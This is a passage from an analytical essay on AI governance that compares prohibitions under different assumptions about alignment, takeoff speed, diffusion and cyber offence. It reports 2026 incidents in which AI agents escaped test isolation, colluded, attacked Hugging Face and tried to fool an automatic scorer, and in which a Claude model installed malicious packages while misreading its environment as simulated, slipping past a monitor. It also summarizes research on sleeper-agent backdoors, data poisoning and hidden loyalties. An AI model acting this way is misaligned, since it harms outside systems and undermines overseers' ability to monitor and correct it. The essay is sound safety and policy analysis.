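From a suffering-focused view, what the probes would build matters more than who owns it. Tomasik might accept a launch if the state agreed not to spread wildlife or run simulations that contain suffering. But even if the state kept its promise, the colony might later rewrite the probes' software.

A launch that nobody stopped could start the colonization race that Bostrom wanted a singleton to prevent, because other states would have a reason to send faster probes. A probe that left a month later at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive first at any star more than about nine light years away, and would need only three and a half times as much energy per kilogram.

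## How hard alignment is, how fast AI improves and how far it spreads

Some differences between the lists come from different expectations about AI. People who expect alignment to fail want above all to stop rival projects. People who expect a sudden leap in capability worry most about whoever achieves it, and people who expect the technology to leak worry about terrorists and small states. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on all three expectations but doesn't settle any.

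### What alignment difficulty does to the list

Suppose ten projects each build a superintelligence, each succeeds or fails at controlling it independently of the others, and a single loss of control is fatal. Suppose also that if no project loses control, there is still a one-in-ten chance that a great-power war ruins the outcome. The table gives the chance of a good outcome at two invented levels of alignment difficulty.

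| | 20% chance that each project loses control | 1% chance that each project loses control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither danger addressed | 10% | 81% |
| War prevented | 11% | 90% |
| Nine of the ten projects stopped | 72% | 89% |

Stopping rival projects does nearly 60 times as much good as preventing the war if alignment is hard, but slightly less if alignment is fairly easy. Someone who thinks alignment is hard (the first column) can therefore leave war, lock-in and most other prohibitions for later, which is the reasoning behind a pivotal act.

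At least one prominent researcher, Paul Christiano, has moved towards the pessimists. He long expected that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

### What AI agents did in 2026

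In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The AI agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

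OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes it partly to agents that would not give up on seemingly impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access for the group, which is closer to what people who fear a takeover expect. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

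Anthropic has examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't. Researchers then re-ran the model from points in the transcript and made those signs clearer. The model hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped.

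Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the test may not predict what they would do on a real network.

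Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour. The incidents of 2026, all survivable, show that present alignment methods are unreliable, but not that a failure in a much more capable system would be fatal.

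### Automating the repairs

A result from August 2026 suggests AI could help fix such faults much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success. For each failure, five copies of Claude read the literature and proposed training methods. They tried each method on a small model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores, and repeated this for up to 48 hours.

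Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, a model that improved from 40 to 85 per cent would have closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 per cent of the gap. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so if a method failed to improve the score on one benchmark, its overall score was zero.

According to Anthropic, the methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is some evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one.

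Claude's best methods also beat proposals from experienced human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on. The comparison favored Claude because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Claude's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it would on a repeat.

The larger limitation is that people already knew how to measure all ten failures. No benchmark would have directed the AI researchers to Mythos 5's biased reasoning before anyone had noticed it. Chen and colleagues cite the concern that automated researchers could be dangerous on problems where flawed human judgement lets their mistakes through. In their own experiment, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. The experiment is some evidence that developers can fix known faults quickly, but little evidence that they can fix a fault that first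 appears in a system too powerful to retrain.

Better investigation of incidents would narrow the dispute. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would study the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training produced them. Auditors could also predict how a new model will act in situations its developers have never tested, then check whether they were right. If their predictions kept failing, the case for banning further development would be stronger. Nobody can run this test on a superintelligence in advance, so some disagreement would remain.

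### When research starts to feed itself

A sudden leap in AI capability would favour one actor, while a gradual rise would favour treaties and balances of power. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If progress were gradual, other states could start their own projects and keep up. Bids for dominance would then be less of a danger than war, ruinous competition or an agreement that made some arrangement permanent.

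A gradual takeoff would also make a pivotal act harder. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first AGI would be unable to destroy everyone's chips all at once. It would have to hack into rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, which could fail or lead to nuclear war.

Whether a leap is likely depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as a condition on three numbers. Let *a* be the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Let *c* be the percentage by which the output of new algorithmic improvements rises when capabilities rise by 1 per cent. Let *d* be the direct effect of a 1 per cent gain in efficiency on that output, which is lower if researchers have already made the easy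 discoveries. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

*d* + *a* × *c* > 1.

Suppose *d* is 0.3, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 1. The total is 0.8, so the growth rate falls over time. If AI became a better researcher and *c* rose to 1.6, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate without more people or chips. The acceleration might not last, because a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could lower *c* again.

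Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate from real data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that growth would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, well short of the fourfold increase needed, but the gain per point seems to be growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of the group call the estimate very loose and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

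Another paper from September 2026 considers what would happen if AI took over AI research completely. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to 董's article on a Chinese financial news site, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper's calculation depends on the returns to research effort, where a value above 1 means that the feedback loop accelerates. Studies of three areas of AI research give central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9. With full automation and similar returns, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

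This calculation doesn't contradict the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, because they measured the present, when people still do much of the research. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its models completed 26 per cent of its AI research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take 50 per cent automation, and a tenfold increase would take 90 per cent.

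This fits Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports no sustained twofold acceleration. That finding offers limited reassurance, because in this simple model speed doubles when automation rises from zero to 50 per cent and also when it rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Most of the acceleration would come late, if the last tasks can be automated at all.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem produces more waste and repetition. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors accept that limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of full automation could prevent an explosion. They also say there is only preliminary evidence that better software alone could cause one, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia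 va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

Economic models also produce different results. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. It reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that a singularity is harder to reach than such models imply, because the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

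If one generation of AI took 12 months to produce the next, and later generations took six months, three months and so on, any number of generations would fit into two years. If every generation took at least a month, at most 12 could follow in a year. A legal waiting period, like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested, would set such a minimum. With a 60-day wait, a company could complete about six generations a year, however capable its AI became. That would prevent a true singularity but might still allow very fast growth, since Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

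AI companies already have much of the data that would help settle this question. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. According to InfoCom, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors want governments to require similar figures from companies and place auditors inside them. Such reports would also show a rival state whether a recursion had begun, information that MAIM lacks.

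### How quickly others catch up

MAIM assumes that the most dangerous AI belongs to a few states with a great deal to lose. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect that only a well-resourced state that controls AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build the first superintelligence. They may be right, but deterrence between two states offers little protection if many others can soon copy that superintelligence.

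*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that AGI that follows orders will spread until someone tells their system to hide, improve itself and attack first. A commenter objects that if the first attack wins, whoever built AGI first could also have used it to stop the others, so a pivotal act would have been feasible. The author replies that decent people would hesitate to use that much force, which gives ruthless people a chance to act first. The author thinks humanity could survive for a while if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligences, and notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

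The number of holders matters even if each is very unlikely to attack. Suppose each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting a catastrophic attack, independently of the others. Over 20 years, the chance of avoiding such an attack would be 96 per cent with two holders, 84 per cent with nine and 14 per cent with 100. Real states watch and imitate one another, so their choices wouldn't be independent. Still, someone who expects 100 holders has good reason to rank small actors' possession of weapons of mass destruction among the most important dangers to prevent.

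Capabilities spread most easily through open models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the frontier by about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI warned that many other models, including open ones, would soon have comparable capabilities. If the same four-to-seven-month lag applied to the models involved in that attack, open models would match them between November 2026 and February 2027.

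That date is uncertain because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, and a lag measured from public releases would start later. Someone who has the weights may also be unable to run them on the scale of the July attack, which involved hundreds of agents, many using enormous amounts of computation. METR estimates that its investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits just to study the incident. Limits on large clusters of chips could therefore reduce the danger even after the weights were public, though they would do less to prevent misuse that needs only one copy of the model, such as getting advice on making a pathogen.

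Measuring the lag separately for each dangerous task would be more useful than a single average. A state deciding whether it can rely on deterrence needs to know when a small group could afford to run a model that can design a pathogen, which can't be read from a general score. Evaluators would also need access to the companies' internal models, because the lag behind public releases could be much shorter than the lag behind the best systems.

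### When speed and spread interact

During an intelligence explosion, the same four-month lag would leave open models far behind. At ten times the usual pace, four months would equal 40 months of ordinary progress. The leading developer might also stop releasing its best models, which would leave others with less to copy.

The table shows which prohibitions become more important in each combination. Uncontrolled superintelligence belongs in every cell, and it would rank higher in each if alignment were harder.

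| | Few holders | Many holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden gains | Bids for dominance and seizures of power | Catastrophic attacks by small groups before defences exist |
| Gradual gains | War, ruinous competition and lock-in by the leading states | Catastrophic attacks by small groups, extortion and mass manipulation |

A ban on rival projects is most important, and hardest to enforce, if alignment is hard and capabilities spread quickly. If alignment is easier and AI improves gradually, governments can work on several prohibitions at once, and a mistake in one is less likely to be irreversible.

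Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that analysts at RAND advise the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows which combination will occur. Some measures, such as placing auditors in AI companies and tracking large chip clusters, would be useful in every combination. Releasing a model's weights, however, would permanently close off an option.

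## Whether defence can keep up, decisions can wait and an enforcer can be trusted

People who agree about how AI will develop can still disagree about what to forbid. They differ on whether defences will keep pace with attacks, how many decisions they can leave to wiser AI advisers, and whether anyone can build an enforcer that keeps to its job.

### If attack stays cheaper than defence

Drexler and Buterin can rely partly on incentives because they expect good defences to make aggression futile. If attack stays easier than defence, those incentives fail, and an order has to forbid the tools of attack as well as their use. It might ban AI built for hacking, the release of model weights that anyone could use to design a pathogen, and unlicensed gene synthesis. Honest people use many of the same tools, so these bans would also hinder legitimate work.

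In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann calls the balance between attack and defence an empirical question and guesses that the world relatively favours defence. This guess rests on the same argument from abundance as Drexler's Paretotopia, and that argument doesn't show that an attack would fail. Ammann adds that people should act as if defence can win, since there may be little anyone can do if it can't. But people could still ban the most dangerous tools in that case.

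The best public evidence on attack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. The full attack on one network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May. With ten attempts each, luck could easily explain the difference. But the newer version was also the first model to complete the attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

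No one was defending either network. The models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests show that AI can take over a small, weakly protected network once it has access, but not that it could get past a competent security team.

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and an older one never did. The better model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

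Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A misconfigured router also let the models skip the outer defences by posing as machines inside the network. Because of this mistake, the result is weaker evidence against the defences AISI had planned, though it may be better evidence about real companies, which make such mistakes too.

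Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organization. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

If an attempt costs $168 and real defences stop 99 attempts in 100, each success costs the attacker $16,800 on average. That is still cheap if a company would pay a large ransom. To deter most thieves, defences would have to fail far less often or get more attackers caught.

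### What AI has done for defenders

AI has helped defenders too. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform for mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave companies access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

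Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, observes that the project was finding a lot of vulnerabilities but software makers had patched almost none of them. He also complains that Anthropic won't release the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* explains that researchers conventionally disclose a flaw 90 days after finding it or, if a patch appears before then, about 45 days after the patch. Open models may take four to six months to match frontier models, but attackers can learn of a flaw from its disclosure within three months of its discovery. Defenders who haven't installed a patch by then have lost most of their head start.

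Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports why Dave Chismon, also of the NCSC, thinks defenders find AI harder to use. Automated tools do well when success is easy to detect, and an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and they are changing systems that people are using. A bad patch can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each change. Better ways of testing patches would reduce this disadvantage, but Chismon considers safe automatic defence an unsolved problem.

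In September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC has since recorded a noticeable increase in attacks that use autonomous tools, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers mostly exploited weak passwords and exposed systems, and the main change was their speed. Ordinary precautions would stop many of these attacks, which supports relying on defence to some extent, though less so for organizations that have neglected those precautions for years.

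### What a biology trial can and cannot show

The evidence on biology points the other way, but it is older and more limited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with help from AI or with only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it.

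Those percentages amount to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It also can't show how much models from late 2026 would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained biologist who already has the manual skills. Neither the trial nor the tests on AISI's networks measured attack against an active defence, which is what the disagreement is about.

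A better cyber test would give attackers and defenders the same models and budgets on the same network, then measure how much the defenders must spend to halve the attackers' success rate. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of its own trials, warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily carry over to real systems, so governments should also record how long organizations take to patch a flaw and how soon attackers use it. For biology, researchers could repeat the trial with many more people and current models. They could also run drills to time how quickly a country can protect itself from an unfamiliar pathogen.

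An order might ban tools for making pathogens but leave most hacking tools legal, even if biological attacks and cyberattacks were equally easy to carry out. A company can restore its computers from a backup after a cyberattack, whereas deaths from a plague are irreversible.

### A test for what can wait

Someone who expects wise AI advisers soon can keep the list short by leaving many decisions to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this for some challenges and offers a test for the rest. In effect, people can leave a challenge to aligned superintelligence if three conditions hold:

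- The challenge arrives after superintelligence can help with it.
- No opportunity to deal with it closes before then.
- Nothing people do now would change how soon that help comes, how good it is or who can use it.

An opportunity can close early in several ways. An early decision may set a precedent that later ones follow. Countries may be willing to share power only until one of them knows who will end up ahead. Some institutions are also slow whatever advice they get. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. An AI that designed a vaccine in an afternoon would face the same delay unless somebody had changed the rule beforehand.

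The last condition is that governments prepare to use the advice. A government could have excellent advisers available and still decide badly if its rules make it hard for officials to use advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to remove these obstacles now.

Claims to space probably meet the first condition, because superintelligence seems likely to arrive before anyone can settle another star system, but they fail the second. Today no country can be sure that it would win a race for the solar system, so all of them have some reason to accept limits. A country with a large lead in robots and rockets would have much less reason. It therefore isn't safe to delay a rule against early claims, though the decision about how to divide the stars can be left to later generations, who would probably make it better.

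Digital minds may fail even the first condition, because companies could create systems that suffer before anyone has a superintelligence to consult. A company whose profits depend on billions of unpaid copies will resist protecting them later, and rights granted by mistake would be hard to withdraw. The safest early rules, such as a temporary limit on mass copying, leave people free to give digital minds more protection or less later. People can wait to decide how many votes a mind with a million copies should have.

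### The case for leaving nearly everything to wiser advisers

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* began as an attempt to write something like a constitution for a world government, but concludes that this can wait. People with much smarter AI advisers would later decide whether to have such a government and, for example, whether to surround the sun with solar collectors. Waiting seems right for the details, because rules written now for technology nobody has built would probably be poor, and a bad treaty might be hard to escape.

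Ammann describes how an AI adviser could represent a client by working out what the client wants, looking for deals that benefit everyone and negotiating many of them at once. Agreements that are too much trouble to negotiate today would then become possible. If so, negotiators who wait might get a better treaty with less effort.

But the advisers would negotiate from whatever positions their clients held by then. Ammann concedes that each party's gains from trade typically depend on what it had at the start, and suggests that this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows fast enough. If Alice starts with two units, Bob starts with one and both double their wealth every year, Bob is always one year behind. That delay would matter little to Bob if the supply of what he wanted kept growing, but the supply of nearest stars doesn't grow, and Alice could use her one-year lead to claim them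 all.

Chismon's point about clear signals may also apply to advice. AI might become good at building probes before it becomes good at deciding who should launch them, because engineers can test whether a probe works more quickly than anyone can test whether a constitution is just. Even the night-watchman essay makes an exception for space, where the watchman would block early claims while other questions waited.

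Researchers could test part of the case for deferral now by giving AI advisers to some teams of negotiators and not others, then comparing the quality of the agreements and how long they took to reach. They could also have AI predict the effects of new policies and check the predictions a year or two later. If the advice were good but governments still took a year to act on it, fewer decisions could wait.

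### Whether anyone can trust the enforcer

An enforcer that kept to its mandate could help prevent most of the dangers on the long list, but if it were secretly loyal to one government, building it would give that government control of the world. Whether an enforcer is a remedy or a danger depends on whether people can check what it will do and stop it from exceeding its mandate.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why the loyalty of AI systems matters. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this protection. The risk of a coup is greatest when AI systems are loyal to a particular leader, when they have secret loyalties, or when a small group has exclusive access to the most capable systems.

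The night watchman needs exclusive capability, because it must be stronger than every other AI to do its job. The signatories therefore have to make sure it isn't loyal to any one of them. They can reject open favouritism when they negotiate the mandate, but a hidden loyalty is much harder to find, and the watchman might pass it on to its successors.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. If an enforcer had a similar trigger, it might be a real war, which inspectors would find difficult to stage convincingly.

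Inspectors do better with more access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This supports the essay's requirement that inspectors have access to the training process. But a government hiding a loyalty in a model would probably try harder to deceive inspectors than the researchers did in this exercise.

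Inspectors could also check the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers keep their data, code and intermediate versions of the model, so that an inspector can rerun parts of the training and see whether they lead from one version to the next.

The inspectors would still have to notice anything harmful in the data. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents could plant a simple hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If inspectors had the complete data and read a random 1.2 per cent of the documents, they would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250. AI readers could feasibly do this, but a well-disguised document could still look harmless to them.

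The signatories would also need to know that the system in use was the one they had inspected. Ammann suggests secure hardware and sensors that reveal tampering. The signatories would have to repeat the checks whenever the system improved itself. If each check were 99 per cent reliable and independent of the others, the chance that 20 in a row were all correct would be about 82 per cent.

A watchman with no hidden loyalty could still overstep its mandate, so it makes sense to limit what any one system can do. The night-watchman essay considers using separate systems to prevent biological attacks, stop unsafe AI and negotiate between countries. A fault in one would then do less damage, provided that it couldn't take control of the others. In case states don't fully trust AI to be aligned, the essay also considers a conventional treaty under which they would build stronger systems gradually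 and inspect one another's training. Under that treaty, there would be no single AI enforcer to protect from tampering, but the order would need to forbid anyone from building one.

Rival governments could test their inspectors before relying on them. One country's experts would plant a loyalty in some AI models and leave others clean, and another country's experts would try to tell them apart. A referee would know which models were which. If the inspectors often missed a planted loyalty, no government should let this kind of AI control its defences. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a superintelligence might hide its aims better than people can hide a loyalty they planted.

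The table links these three disagreements, and the earlier ones about alignment, speed and spread, to the prohibitions they affect.

| Belief | Prohibitions it adds or makes more urgent | Prohibitions it removes or postpones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment is very hard | Building rival superintelligences | War, lock-in and most others |
| AI improves in sudden leaps | Bids for dominance; seizures of power | Ruinous competition |
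| Dangerous AI spreads to many holders | Weapons of mass destruction in small hands; extortion; mass manipulation | None |
| Attack stays cheaper than defence | Making or releasing tools of attack | None |
| Wiser advisers can handle nearly everything later | None | Most rules on digital minds and the long-term use of space |
| Nobody can verify or restrain an enforcer | Building a single all-powerful enforcer | Tampering with the enforcer |
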